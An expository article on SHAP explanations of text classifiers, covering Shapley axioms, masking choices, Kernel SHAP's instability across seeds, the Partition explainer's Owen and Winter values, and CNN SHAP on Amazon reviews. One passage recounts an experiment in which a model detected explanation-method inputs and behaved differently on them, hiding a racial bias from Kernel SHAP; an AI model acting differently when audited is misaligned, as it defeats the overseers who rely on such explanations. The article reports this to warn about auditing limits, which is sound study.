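# SHAP explanations of text classifiers: what they show in sentiment, emotion and news tasks

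## What a SHAP value says about a word

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a machine-learning model's output by dividing it among the parts of the input. Each part gets a number, called its attribution. In text classification, the parts are words or pieces of words. The result is usually shown as a sentence in which words that raised the score are shaded red and words that lowered it are shaded blue. The calculation comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington turned it into a general framework for explaining models and released software that is also called SHAP.

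A text classifier sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative, joy and anger, or real and fake news. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The classifier takes these tokens and outputs a score for each class. The scores are often probabilities, so a film review might get 0.93 for "positive" and 0.07 for "negative". The scores come without reasons, and nobody can find the reasons by reading the model's parameters, which may number a hundred million. SHAP is one way to explain a score in terms of the words in the text.

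### Encoders and convolutional networks

Many of today's text classifiers descend from BERT, an encoder that Google researchers released in 2018. An encoder is a network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) and does not write new text. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) gave the network a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, so a rare word may be split into several, and put a special classification marker in front of every text. Each token starts with a vector that encodes its identity and position. The network then revises every vector using all the others, to the left and right, through an operation called self-attention. It does this in twelve layers in the smaller version (110 million parameters) and twenty-four in the larger (340 million). By the last layer, the vector for "good" in "not good film" also depends on "not". The classifying part, which is much smaller, multiplies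 the marker's final vector by a matrix with one row per class, and a function called softmax turns the results into probabilities. In pre-training, the network learns to recover the 15% of tokens that the researchers have hidden in a large body of text. Fine-tuning on labelled examples then adjusts all the parameters to one task, which took Devlin and colleagues at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, Google's specialised hardware.

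A convolutional neural network, or CNN, works with short windows of text. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) starts with each word as a vector of 300 numbers, learned beforehand from 100 billion words of Google News. A filter is a set of weights that slides along the sentence and produces one number for every window of three, four or five words. The network keeps only the largest number from each filter, regardless of its position in the sentence, and passes these 300 maxima (from 100 filters of each width) to a softmax layer. Training can also adjust the word vectors. In the original vectors the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good", since the two words appear in similar contexts; after Kim trained on film reviews it was "terrible". A three-word filter covers "not good film" at once, so a CNN too can respond to the phrase as well as its words. Kim's best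 variant labelled 88.1% of sentences correctly on SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences marked positive or negative. The larger BERT reached 94.9% four years later.

Both designs are old, and a large generative model can label text when prompted. Encoders are still used mostly because they are cheaper. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares three fine-tuned models from the BERT family with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four English datasets. The two generative models, both since superseded, were given a prompt and at most a few examples. The models were scored by macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and counts every class equally. On SST-2 the best encoder and the best prompted model tied at 94.4. On news topics the encoders led by 94.6 to 91.4, and on long film reviews Claude led by 96.5 to 94.8. Classifying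 a million SST-2 sentences cost between 5 and 8 dollars with the encoders and between 192 and 600 dollars with the prompted models. The encoders were not always faster. On the long reviews, GPT-4o had a median response time of 345 milliseconds, compared with 480 for BERT. Newer generative models may well have overturned some of the accuracy results, but such a large price gap is harder to close.

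Accuracy also depends on the language. *SAINT*, by Yimam, Belay and colleagues, compared encoders with prompted models on sentiment in social-media posts and comments, using a few thousand training examples at most. The best encoder beat every prompted model in Hausa (F1 of 93 to 67) and Amharic. Prompted models did better in German (81 to 71) and slightly better in English.

Researchers are still building new encoders. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) describes *ModernBERT*, which takes texts of up to 8,192 tokens and borrows several parts from generative models. *moBERTo* (2026) adapts it to Portuguese and cites document classification among the tasks that production systems still give to encoders. In *ModernELECTRA*, Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) call encoders "the workhorse of production NLP" (natural language processing). They trained one with 31 million parameters,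 small enough for ordinary processors and portable devices. It scores 86.0 on the GLUE language benchmark, against 84.7 for the smaller BERT. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) reached 91.0 with a larger model, and they list filtering training data for generative models among the uses of encoders. Downloads are loose evidence that encoders are still in demand. According to theCUBE Research, models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads among repositories that state a size, but that figure includes models of every type.

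Encoders also suit SHAP because they return a probability for every class and cost little to run. SHAP needs a number to divide among the words, and it must run the classifier many times for each text. Valdes Gonzalez notes that commercial generative models typically return only a label, or likelihoods that users cannot compare across versions or providers.

### From a classifier to a game

Game theorists use the word "game" for any situation in which a group earns something together. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees come to work. Given the profit for every possible set of employees, the problem is to decide how much of the day's profit each employee deserves. One could measure what an employee adds when working alone, or what the company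 loses when that employee stays at home. These two amounts can differ a great deal, because employees help and hinder one another.

To explain a classifier, SHAP treats the tokens of one text as the employees and the score of one class as the profit. The value function, written *v*(*S*), is the model's output when only the tokens in the set *S* are present. It equals the ordinary output when every token is present, and the base value, from which all the attributions are measured, when none are. A classifier does not come with this function because it was not built to handle missing tokens, so whoever computes the explanation has to decide whether to delete them or replace them with a placeholder or other words.

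Once *v* is fixed, the Shapley value of token *i* in a text with the token set *F* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the token's marginal contribution, which is the change in output when *i* is added to the tokens in *S*. The sum runs over every set *S* of the other tokens. If the tokens arrive one at a time in random order, there are |*F*|! possible orders, and in |*S*|!(|*F*|−|*S*|−1)! of them the tokens that arrive before *i* are exactly those in *S*. The fraction is the probability of this happening, so the Shapley value is the token's average marginal contribution over all orders. The order of arrival is unrelated to word order, and the words keep their places in the sentence throughout.

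The usual justification for choosing this average over others is a set of four axioms, which Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues (2022) set out for language models in *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods*.

- Efficiency: the attributions of all tokens add up to the whole of what there is to share. For a classifier that is the difference between the output for the full text and the base value.
- Symmetry: two tokens that make the same difference to every set they could join get the same score.
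- Dummy: a token that never changes the output gets zero.
- Additivity: if an output is the sum of two other outputs, a token's score for the sum is the sum of its scores for the two.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. The *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics traces the original proof to Shapley's 1953 paper, which combined efficiency and the dummy axiom into one axiom. That proof applies the axioms to all possible games, but an explanation concerns a single game. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) showed that it is enough to apply them to the games that can be built from the parts of that single game.

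### "Not good film"

Suppose a sentiment classifier outputs the probability that the review "not good film" is positive. The output is 0.50 with no words present, 0.40 with "not" alone, 0.90 with "good" alone and 0.20 with both. Adding "film" never changes it. In these invented figures, "good" is strongly positive by itself and "not good" is negative, as one would hope. The three words can be added in six different orders.

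| Order of arrival | "not" adds | "good" adds | "film" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, good, film | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0 |
| not, film, good | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0 |
| film, not, good | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0 |
| good, not, film | −0.70 | +0.40 | 0 |
| good, film, not | −0.70 | +0.40 | 0 |
| film, good, not | −0.70 | +0.40 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.40 | +0.10 | 0 |

In the first row, adding "not" to an empty text lowers the output from 0.50 to 0.40, and adding "good" then lowers it to 0.20. In the fourth row, "good" comes first and raises the output to 0.90, and "not" then lowers it by 0.70. The averages are −0.40 for "not", +0.10 for "good" and 0 for "film", as the dummy axiom requires for "film". They sum to −0.30, which is 0.20 − 0.50, as efficiency requires.

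The word "good" has a positive score, so a SHAP plot would colour it as evidence for a favourable review. In this review, however, deleting "good" raises the probability of "positive" from 0.20 to 0.40. The score of +0.10 is the average of the +0.40 that "good" adds when "not" is absent and the −0.20 that it adds when "not" is present, and only the −0.20 describes the review as written. A Shapley value measures how much a word contributes on average over all the partial versions of the text, so a reader who treats it as the effect of deleting the word is misinterpreting it.

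Neither deletion effects nor solo effects add up to the total change in the classifier's output, which is −0.30. The deletion effects are −0.70 for "not" and −0.20 for "good", which sum to −0.90. The solo effects are −0.10 and +0.40, which sum to +0.30. Both sums are wrong because the two words also have a joint effect. Their solo effects predict an output of 0.80 for the pair, but the classifier gives 0.20. The Shapley value assigns half of this −0.60 difference to each word, which changes "not" from −0.10 to −0.40 and "good" from +0.40 to +0.10. The equal split follows from symmetry, but a person who knows English would probably attribute the reversal to "not".

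SHAP values also depend on the scale of the output. Many classifiers compute log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of a class's probability to the probability against it) before they compute probabilities, and one can explain the log-odds instead. For the same text and model, "not" then gets −1.99 and "good" +0.61, so the ratio between their magnitudes falls from 4 to about 3.3.

### What Lundberg and Lee added

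Shapley values had served to explain models before 2017. Mosca and colleagues trace the idea back to work on regression in 2001, and by 2014 researchers had ways of estimating the values from a sample of the possible sets. What Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, contributed was a common frame. They treated an explanation as a small model in its own right, with a switch for each part of the input that is 1 when the part is present and 0 when it is absent:

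$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i$$

Here *M* is the number of parts, $z'_i$ is the switch for part *i*, and $\phi_0$ is the base value. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods produce explanations of this additive form, including LIME and DeepLIFT, which nobody had connected with game theory. They proved that only one explanation of this form has three properties. Local accuracy means that the explanation reproduces the model's output for the text in question. Missingness means that a part absent from the input gets no credit. Consistency means that a part's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much as before, whichever other parts are present. That one explanation is the set of Shapley values, so methods that assign different numbers must violate local accuracy or consistency in some cases. The paper also introduced two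 faster estimation methods, Kernel SHAP for any model and Deep SHAP for neural networks.

For the three-word review, the explanation model is 0.50 − 0.40 for "not" + 0.10 for "good". With both words included, it gives 0.20, exactly the classifier's output. With "good" alone it gives 0.60, while the classifier gives 0.90, and with "not" alone it gives 0.10, while the classifier gives 0.40. Local accuracy guarantees a match only for the full text being explained, so the scores are a poor guide to what the classifier would do if someone shortened or otherwise edited the review.

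The axioms give a unique solution only once *v* is fixed, and *v* depends on how parts of the input are removed. Changing what stands in for a missing word changes *v*, and with it the SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee defined *v* as the model's expected output given the parts that are present, which is hard to compute, and offered simpler approximations. By 2022, Chen and colleagues could count 24 distinct algorithms called Shapley value explanations, which differ in how they remove features and how they estimate the result.

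### From one text to many

The explanations so far have been local, meaning that each accounts for the prediction on a single text. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many texts. In *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models*, Choudhary, Chatterjee and Saha (2022) hold that a global explanation should let a person understand the whole model from its parameters and weights, as is possible with a short decision tree. No one can understand BERT this way. SHAP users use the term in a weaker sense, for a summary of many local explanations.

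The standard summary of a word's SHAP values across many texts is the mean absolute score. For the word "good" in a thousand reviews, this is the average of all its SHAP values with the signs dropped. Words with the highest averages go at the top of a chart. Dropping the signs keeps opposite effects from cancelling. A word that scores +0.30 in one review and −0.30 in another has a plain average of zero, though it mattered in both, and a mean absolute score of 0.30. However, the chart no longer shows direction, so a reader cannot tell whether a word near the top raises the model's score for the class, lowers it, or does each in different reviews.

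Averaging SHAP values across examples works better for tables than for text. In a table of loan applicants, the income column means the same thing for everyone. A SHAP value in text belongs to one token at one place in one sentence, but the chart groups these values by spelling, so the "good" in "not good film" and the "good" in "good grief" end up in the same average. The ranking also depends on which reviews the average covers. If it covers only the reviews that contain a word, a rare word with a score of 0.40 in a single review will rank above a common one that scores 0.20 in five hundred. If it covers all the reviews and counts an absent word as zero, the common word will rank far higher. Both methods are defensible, but a chart of "most important words" means little unless its makers say which one they used.

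### LIME, attention and gradients

LIME is one of three other word-scoring methods that often appear alongside SHAP. Slightly older than SHAP, it runs the classifier on altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Unlike SHAP's weights, LIME's were chosen by rule of thumb, and the choice can change the scores. For the review "not good film", LIME's score for "good" would approach −0.20 if the weighting were narrow enough and there were no penalty for complexity. That is the effect of adding "good" to the rest of the review, whereas SHAP gives the word +0.10.

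Attention weights are numbers inside an encoder that determine how much each token's vector draws on every other token at a given layer. The encoder already computes them for each prediction. But they have no positive or negative sign, they are not tied to any class, and the smaller BERT has 144 sets of them (twelve in each of twelve layers). Choudhary and colleagues report that many people consider attention interpretable by design, but add that someone still has to verify this.

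Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes when a token's vector changes slightly. Integrated Gradients, which Yimam and colleagues applied to their sentiment encoders, adds up these rates along a straight line from a neutral baseline to the actual text. The points along that line are mixtures of vectors that don't correspond to any word, whereas SHAP adds or removes whole tokens. Gradient methods also need access to the inside of the model, while the general form of SHAP needs only its outputs.

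### Faithful and plausible

An explanation's faithfulness is how well it reflects what determined the model's output, and its plausibility is how reasonable it looks to a person.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the classifier. A classifier that had learned to go by the length of a review could still come with a chart that highlights "wonderful" and "dreadful", and most readers would find it convincing. Lundberg and Lee's experiment with human judges is evidence about plausibility. They told people recruited online about a sickness score that is 5 when a patient has only one of two symptoms, fever or cough, 2 when the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. They then asked them to divide the 2 points between the symptoms, for which the Shapley values are 1 and 1. A second group divided a prize of 5 dollars among three men, where the prize depended only on the best of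 their quiz scores. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. But these judges knew the rule that produced the number, and it had only two or three inputs, whereas someone looking at the shaded words of a film review has no such rule to check them against.

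## How words are removed and scores estimated

Computing *v*(*S*) for "not good film" without "good" requires choosing what the classifier receives in place of the missing word. Four choices are common, and each slightly changes what the SHAP value measures.

| Method | What the classifier reads without "good" | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "not film" | The effect of writing the word at all |
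| Mask token | "not ____ film" | The effect of this word compared with a blank |
| Random words | "not Tuesday film", "not under film" and so on, averaged | The effect of this word compared with an arbitrary one |
| Language-model samples | "not bad film", "not great film" and so on, averaged | The effect of learning the word after guessing it from the rest |

Deleting words is the simplest way to remove them, but it pushes the remaining words together. A three-word filter in a CNN cannot cover both "not" and "good" in "not a very good film", but it can once "a very" is deleted. The scores of "a" and "very" therefore include the effect of keeping "not" and "good" apart.

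Replacing a removed word with a mask token keeps the other words in their original positions. BERT's tokenizer has a mask token from pre-training. The current SHAP documentation gives the tokenizer's mask token as the default for text, with "..." as the fallback for tokenizers that have none. The software can also collapse a run of hidden tokens into a single placeholder. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) instead used the padding token, which normally fills out short texts to a common length. They describe this choice as common practice.

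A classifier can favour one class even when every word has been replaced by a placeholder. *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, a programmer's debugging notes in Chinese, logs a run on the sentence "What a great movie! if you have no taste." The classifier was DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SST-2. Given only eleven mask tokens, it returned 67% negative. All attributions in that run are therefore measured from a mildly negative baseline.

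Replacing hidden words with random ones avoids relying on a single placeholder, but it requires running the classifier several times for each subset. SHAP does something similar for tables, filling a hidden column with values from other rows and averaging the outputs. Its text masker produces only one masked version of each subset, so averaging over text requires a custom masker that returns several.

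Sampling replacements for hidden words from a language model comes closest to Lundberg and Lee's original definition of *v*. In lecture slides, Lee (2022) describes this as fixing the known features, considering all possible values of the others, and averaging the predictions weighted by how probable those values are given what is known. The filled-in sentences read like real ones, but words the classifier ignores can get credit. Suppose a classifier reacts only to "delightful" in the review "Bravo, delightful". Its average output is 0.50 when both words are hidden and 0.90 whenever "delightful" is present. When only "Bravo" is visible, the language model mostly fills the gap with positive words, and the average is 0.70. "Bravo" then gets +0.10 and "delightful" +0.30. With a mask token and the same base value, "Bravo" would get 0 and "delightful" +0.40. The dummy axiom holds in both cases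 because it applies to *v*, which includes the language model when one is used to fill the gaps. The mask-token scores better show which words the classifier uses.

### Sentences nobody would write

The methods that need little computation all give the classifier text unlike its training data. BERT's pre-training hides only 15% of the tokens, and fine-tuning normally uses complete texts, so the classifier has not been trained to label sentences full of blanks. The Shapley value depends heavily on such sentences. For a token in a 20-token text, the formula gives equal weight to each number of other tokens present, from 0 to 19. Hiding the token leaves 15% or less of the text masked in only three of these 20 cases, so most of the average comes from sentences with a larger share of tokens masked than in BERT's pre-training.

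A model can behave differently on such inputs. Fulop (2024), in *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, repeated an experiment by Slack and colleagues, who had built a model that detects the artificial inputs of explanation methods. The model decided by race alone on real records of criminal defendants but behaved differently on artificial ones. Kernel SHAP gave sizeable scores to several other features, which concealed the bias. The data were tabular and the deception was deliberate, but a text classifier could unintentionally respond oddly to half-masked sentences, and its scores would look like any others.

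### Kernel SHAP

Running the classifier on every subset of tokens is also slow. Each token is either present or absent, so a text of 20 tokens has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets. Yang and colleagues recorded about a hundredth of a second per subset for BERT on short texts. At that speed, running them all would take roughly three hours, and a text of 30 tokens would take about four months. Practical methods run a small fraction of the subsets and estimate the rest.

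Kernel SHAP does this by regression. It draws a subset of the tokens, masks the others, runs the classifier and records the output. After a few hundred or a few thousand such runs, it looks for the additive explanation (a base value plus one number per word) that best fits the recorded outputs. For a text of *L* tokens it minimises

$$\sum_{S}\pi(S)\Bigl[v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2,\qquad \pi(S)=\frac{L-1}{\binom{L}{|S|}\,|S|\,(L-|S|)}$$

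on the condition that the attributions add up to the full output minus the base value. The weight π(*S*) is what makes the answer a Shapley value. It favours subsets that are almost empty or almost full. With 20 tokens, about 30% of the total weight goes to the 40 subsets with one token present or one missing, and under 3% to the 184,756 subsets with exactly ten. A program can apply the weights in the regression or, as Yang and colleagues describe, draw subsets with these probabilities and fit an ordinary regression.

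"Not good film" has six subsets besides the empty and the full text, all with the same weight. A regression on all six gives −0.40 for "not", +0.10 for "good" and 0 for "film", which are exactly the Shapley values. Suppose instead that the sample contained only the three one-word texts, with outputs of 0.40 for "not", 0.90 for "good" and 0.50 for "film". The best fit that still adds up to −0.30 is then −0.30, +0.20 and −0.20. "Film" now looks as important as "good", although it never changes the output. This happens because none of the sampled texts contains both "not" and "good", so the regression spreads their joint effect over all three words.

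### One text, five seeds

Such sampling errors appear when someone repeats an explanation with a different seed, the number that starts a program's random draws. Yang and colleagues did this with two fine-tuned BERT classifiers. One labelled Yelp reviews as positive or negative, and the other labelled sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They explained 500 texts from each dataset five times and compared the token rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means that two runs put the tokens in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

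| Method | Rank correlation, Yelp | Shared tokens in top five, Yelp | Seconds per text, Yelp | Rank correlation, MNLI | Seconds per text, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 25 subsets | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| Kernel SHAP, 200 subsets | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 2.0 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 subsets | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 | 0.52 | 20.4 |
| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 subsets | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 | 0.76 | 89.5 |
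| 25 random orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.7 | 0.75 | 128.1 |

The last row uses a different estimator, Shapley value sampling. It adds the tokens one at a time in 25 random orders, as in the six-row table for "not good film", and averages each token's contribution across them.

With 200 subsets, two runs on the same Yelp review agreed on about one of the five top tokens, so the "most important words" highlighted at that budget depend mostly on the random seed. Yang and colleagues report that 25, 200 and 2,000 subsets are typical in the literature. They count 0.40 as moderate agreement, and on Yelp even 2,000 subsets fell just short of it. Agreement was lower for longer texts, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. Their explanation, which fits the "film" example, is that short phrases can decide a label and longer texts contain more of them, so a small sample misses many of the combinations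 that matter.

They also warn against judging stability by the average squared difference between scores. On Yelp, Kernel SHAP with 25 subsets had an average squared difference of 0.00, to two decimals, even though there was almost no agreement in how the scores ranked the words.

To fix this, they trained a second BERT to predict the scores directly from the text, without running the classifier on any masked version. They call this amortized estimation, because one long round of computation serves all later texts. They trained the estimator on scores from the 25-order method and compared its output with that method's scores on the test texts. It took less than 50 milliseconds per text. On Yelp, its rankings had a correlation of 0.61 with the 25-order scores, compared with 0.24 for Kernel SHAP with 200 subsets and 0.51 with 2,000. On MNLI, its correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.35 for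 Kernel SHAP with 200 subsets and 0.60 with 2,000. The estimator trained on Yelp also worked on film-review sentences from SST-2, with a correlation of about 0.50 at 0.017 seconds per text. Kernel SHAP with 100 subsets reached 0.46 at 1.6 seconds.

The speed is impressive, but I would not call the instability solved. Once trained, the estimator gives the same scores every time, but retraining it with another seed produces rankings that have a correlation of only 0.76 with the old ones on Yelp and 0.77 on MNLI. The randomness has moved from the explanation to the training, where users are less likely to see it. The target scores are also estimates, because exact values are infeasible to compute for texts of this length. And because the estimator never queries the classifier about the text being explained, it has to rely on how similar words affected predictions in other texts. Yang and colleagues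 acknowledge that it can miss rare tokens, and they suggest starting from its prediction and adding a few random orders. With five orders, this raised the Yelp correlation from 0.61 to 0.71, but five orders without the estimator already gave 0.69.

More recent work also tries to sample better subsets. According to its *general usage* guide, the shapr package reweights Kernel SHAP's sample using a "paired" strategy from 2025 to reduce the variance. Pairing means also running the complement of each subset. For "not good film", the complements of the three one-word texts are the three two-word texts, and adding them restores the exact answer. By default, shapr can also keep sampling until the standard deviation of every score is below 2% of the range of the scores, which is a more sensible stopping rule than a fixed number of subsets. The guide is not specific to text. Another library, shapiq,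 offers newer estimators such as SPEX, ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP, and a worked example on sentiment.

### The Partition explainer

Unless the user picks an algorithm, the SHAP software uses the Partition explainer for text, so users usually get neither Kernel SHAP nor random orders. An older copy of SHAP's *_explainer.py* shows the selection rule, and SHAP's current notebook *Using custom functions and tokenizers* still uses the Partition explainer for a BERT emotion classifier without specifying it. The explanation library ferret also uses it by default and labels the result "Partition SHAP", which is more informative than the plain "SHAP" on most charts.

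The Partition explainer first builds a tree over the text by joining neighbouring tokens into pairs, then pairs into longer stretches, until one group covers everything. In the logged run, the tree joined "great" with "movie", then "What a" with "great movie", then added the exclamation mark. The second half, "if you have no taste.", formed a separate group. The explainer then works down from the top, estimating how much credit to give each half of a split by switching the halves on and off. The four outputs at the first split between words are shown below, with log-odds calculated from the logged probabilities.

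| Visible text | Probability of "positive" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.334 | −0.69 |
| "What a great movie!" | 0.9998 | 8.45 |
| "if you have no taste." | 0.046 | −3.03 |
| Everything | 0.9998 | 8.78 |

The second half lowers the log-odds by 2.34 when the first half is hidden and raises them by 0.33 when the first half is visible. Its credit is the average, −1.00. The same calculation gives the first half +10.47, and the two add up to the total change of 9.47. The explainer then divides each half's credit between its own two parts, again with the neighbouring group first hidden and then visible, and continues down to single tokens.

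The classifier missed the sarcasm: adding "if you have no taste." to "What a great movie!" made it slightly more confident that the review was positive. The explanation still gives the clause a negative score, which comes entirely from the version in which "What a great movie!" was masked. A reader who sees the clause shaded blue may conclude that it made the classifier less confident in the full review, and so underestimate the classifier's error.

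The explainer did not score every token individually. "Great" and "movie" received the same score to seven decimals, 3.8936163. So did "What" and "a", at 1.22 each, and all six tokens of the second half, at −0.167 each. When the software stops at a group, it divides the group's credit equally among the tokens, so identical scores on neighbouring words are a sign that they were scored together. An older page of the documentation, SHAP's *Partition explainer*, states that the algorithm often leaves credit on groups and says this is reasonable for text, where a score for a continuous stretch makes sense. That is fair if the reader knows the score belongs to the whole stretch, but a chart that colours "movie" exactly as red as "great" suggests that the classifier found them equally favourable, although neither was measured alone.

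In exchange, the Partition explainer needs little computation, and its scores barely depend on the random seed. It follows a fixed tree instead of drawing random subsets, so Yang and colleagues' figures do not apply to it. SHAP's *_partition.py* uses random numbers only to break ties over which group to split next. Masking whole stretches also leaves more readable remnants, such as "What a great movie!", but further down the tree the sentences become as fragmented as Kernel SHAP's.

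### The tree changes the answer

Repeatable scores can still depend on an arbitrary choice of tree. Suppose the phrase "over the moon" adds 0.60 to the probability of joy when all three words are present, and nothing if any of them is missing. The three words are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 0.20.

If the tree joins "over" and "the" first, the pair adds 0 at the top split when "moon" is hidden and 0.60 when it is visible, for an average of 0.30. "Moon" gets 0.30 in the same way. The pair then splits its 0.30 equally, so "over" and "the" get 0.15 each. A tree that joined "the" and "moon" first would give 0.30 to "over" instead. The classifier is the same in all three calculations, but "moon" scores highest in one, "over" scores highest in another, and no single word scores highest in the other.

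These tree-based scores are Owen values. An Owen value averages a token's contribution over only the orders in which the members of each group arrive together. Efficiency still holds, but symmetry holds only among tokens in the same position in the tree. Grouping makes no difference if the words do not interact, and according to the current SHAP documentation, Owen and Shapley values are the same for linear models. The tree affects the scores more when a classifier depends more on phrases.

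There is a reasonable case for groups. The documentation notes that a group's total credit does not depend on the model's output when only part of the group is masked. Fulop gives an example with three features, where the output is 1 if the third is present with at least one of the other two. The Shapley values are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. If the two interchangeable features form a group, the values become 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which Fulop finds more consistent with how the model works. I find that persuasive when the groups reflect something real, such as a set phrase, but SHAP builds its text tree from the tokens and their order, without using the classifier.

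There is little evidence on how much this matters for text. In SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0*, which predicts house prices from eight features, the tree-based values came close to the exact ones, but this is an easier test than a sentence full of negations and idioms. For images, *ShapBPT* (2026) calls SHAP's fixed hierarchies inflexible and replaces them with a tree fitted to the picture, which produced accurate scores with fewer runs of the model.

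### Owen values or Winter values

Fulop also argues that the name "Owen values" in SHAP's documentation is wrong for the Partition explainer's output. Guillermo Owen's value, from 1977, has one level of groups, but the Partition explainer nests groups inside groups. Eyal Winter published a value for nested groups in 1989, and according to Fulop, the explainer's output is a special case of it in which every group has exactly two parts.

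With three words, there is only one grouping to make, so the Winter and Owen values agree, but with four they can differ. Suppose four words add 0.80 to the score only when all are present, and the tree joins the first two, then adds the third, then the fourth. The Winter values are 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. Owen values, with the first three words as a single group, would be about 0.13 for each of those three and 0.40 for the fourth. SHAP's output may therefore not match the values given by the textbook Owen formula.

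The SHAP project has partly accepted this point. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.48.0 of June 2025 added Fulop's code, including a new explainer that lets users choose groups of any size. The California notebook now labels the Partition explainer's output "Binary Winter values" and explains that Winter values are another name for recursive Owen values. The Partition explainer's reference page still calls them Owen values. The scores are the same whichever name is used, but a paper that reports them as "Shapley values" is wrong.

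### The smaller settings

One setting is the output scale, which already changed the scores for "not good film". By default, SHAP explains whatever number the classifier returns, but an option converts probabilities to log-odds, which the documentation describes as "more naturally additive". The choice matters more for the film review. In log-odds, "What a great movie!" gets +10.47 and "if you have no taste." gets −1.00, about a tenth as much. In probabilities, the scores are +0.81 and −0.14, so the second clause has more than a sixth of the weight of the first. Probabilities flatten near 0 and 1, so a word that adds to an already confident prediction gets a score close to zero on that scale.

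*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) defines *v*(*S*) from an encoder's attention weights instead of the model's output. In its first version, *v*(*S*) is the sum of the attention weights from the classification marker to the tokens in *S*. A sum has no interactions between tokens, so each token's Shapley value is its own attention weight. These scores satisfy the Shapley axioms, but they describe the attention and do not directly explain the prediction.

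If the tokenizer splits a rare word in two, people usually add the two scores to get one for the word. The sum is a legitimate share of the output, but it is not the Shapley value the word would get as a single player. Suppose a two-word phrase adds 0.60 only when complete, and its first word is split into two pieces. The three tokens get 0.20 each, so the split word receives 0.40 and the whole one 0.20. With words as players, each would get 0.30. Splitting a word can thus double its importance relative to its neighbour. A tree that joins the pieces first avoids this, since it gives them 0.15 each. SHAP's emotion notebook instead uses a custom tokenizer that makes whole words the players. This tokenizer has no mask token, so the hidden words become "..." and the base value also changes.

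Encoders also add special markers at the start and end of a text. In the logged run these could not be masked, so both got a score of exactly zero. Those zeros result from the set-up and provide no information about the classifier. The tree still included both markers, and each additional level doubles the work, so the software ran every distinct masked sentence four times, according to the debugging notes.

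That uses up part of the evaluation budget, the maximum number of runs per text. The older copy of the Partition explainer's code sets it at 500. Under that code's rules, the tree for the eleven-token film review needs 494 runs to reach every token. A balanced tree over 32 tokens needs 682, one over 128 tokens needs 10,922, and one over 512 tokens, the usual limit for BERT-style models, needs 174,762. The explainer uses its runs first on the groups that change the output most. When it reaches the limit, it divides the credit for each remaining group equally among the group's tokens. With the default budget, most words in a news article of several hundred words therefore get a share of their group's score instead of an individually estimated one.

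## Sentiment classifiers: opinion words, phrases and negation

SHAP values can be computed for a convolutional network without giving the classifier partly masked sentences. The network reduces every text to a fixed number of values before classifying it, and SHAP can treat those values as the players instead of the words. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2020) developed such a method, CNN SHAP, in *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models*. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, whose industry must explain its models to regulators. BERT and its successors have since overtaken this kind of network, but CNN SHAP is a rare attempt to score whole phrases, and the paper reports enough numbers for readers to check how the scores behave.

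### Filters as players

The network has 150 filters. Fifty cover one word at a time, fifty cover two and fifty cover three. Each filter keeps only its largest value, which can be traced to one word or phrase in the text. A final layer multiplies the 150 values by learned weights, adds them up and converts the sum into the probability that the review is positive.

CNN SHAP runs Kernel SHAP on the 150 filter values and credits each filter's score to the phrase the filter picked. It removes a filter by substituting values the filter took in other reviews, so the text stays whole. There are 150 players whether a review has 20 words or 500. "No problems" can be a single player, whereas in "not good film" SHAP had to split the joint effect of two words between them.

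Zhao and colleagues trained the network on 50,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and kept 25,000 for testing, but they do not report its accuracy. They print the highest scores for five reviews and do not say how they chose the reviews. The scores below come from the first three: a favourable review, a complaint about a television and a mixed review.

| Review | Phrase | Score | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
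| Favourable | "no problems" | +1.192 | "had no problems" |
| Favourable | "rca" | +0.248 | "replaced the rca adapter for free" |
| Complaint | "horrible" | −0.423 | "horrible tv" |
| Complaint | "half an hour" | −0.255 | "about 10 minutes to half an hour" |
| Mixed | "easy" | +0.728 | "it is easy to use" |
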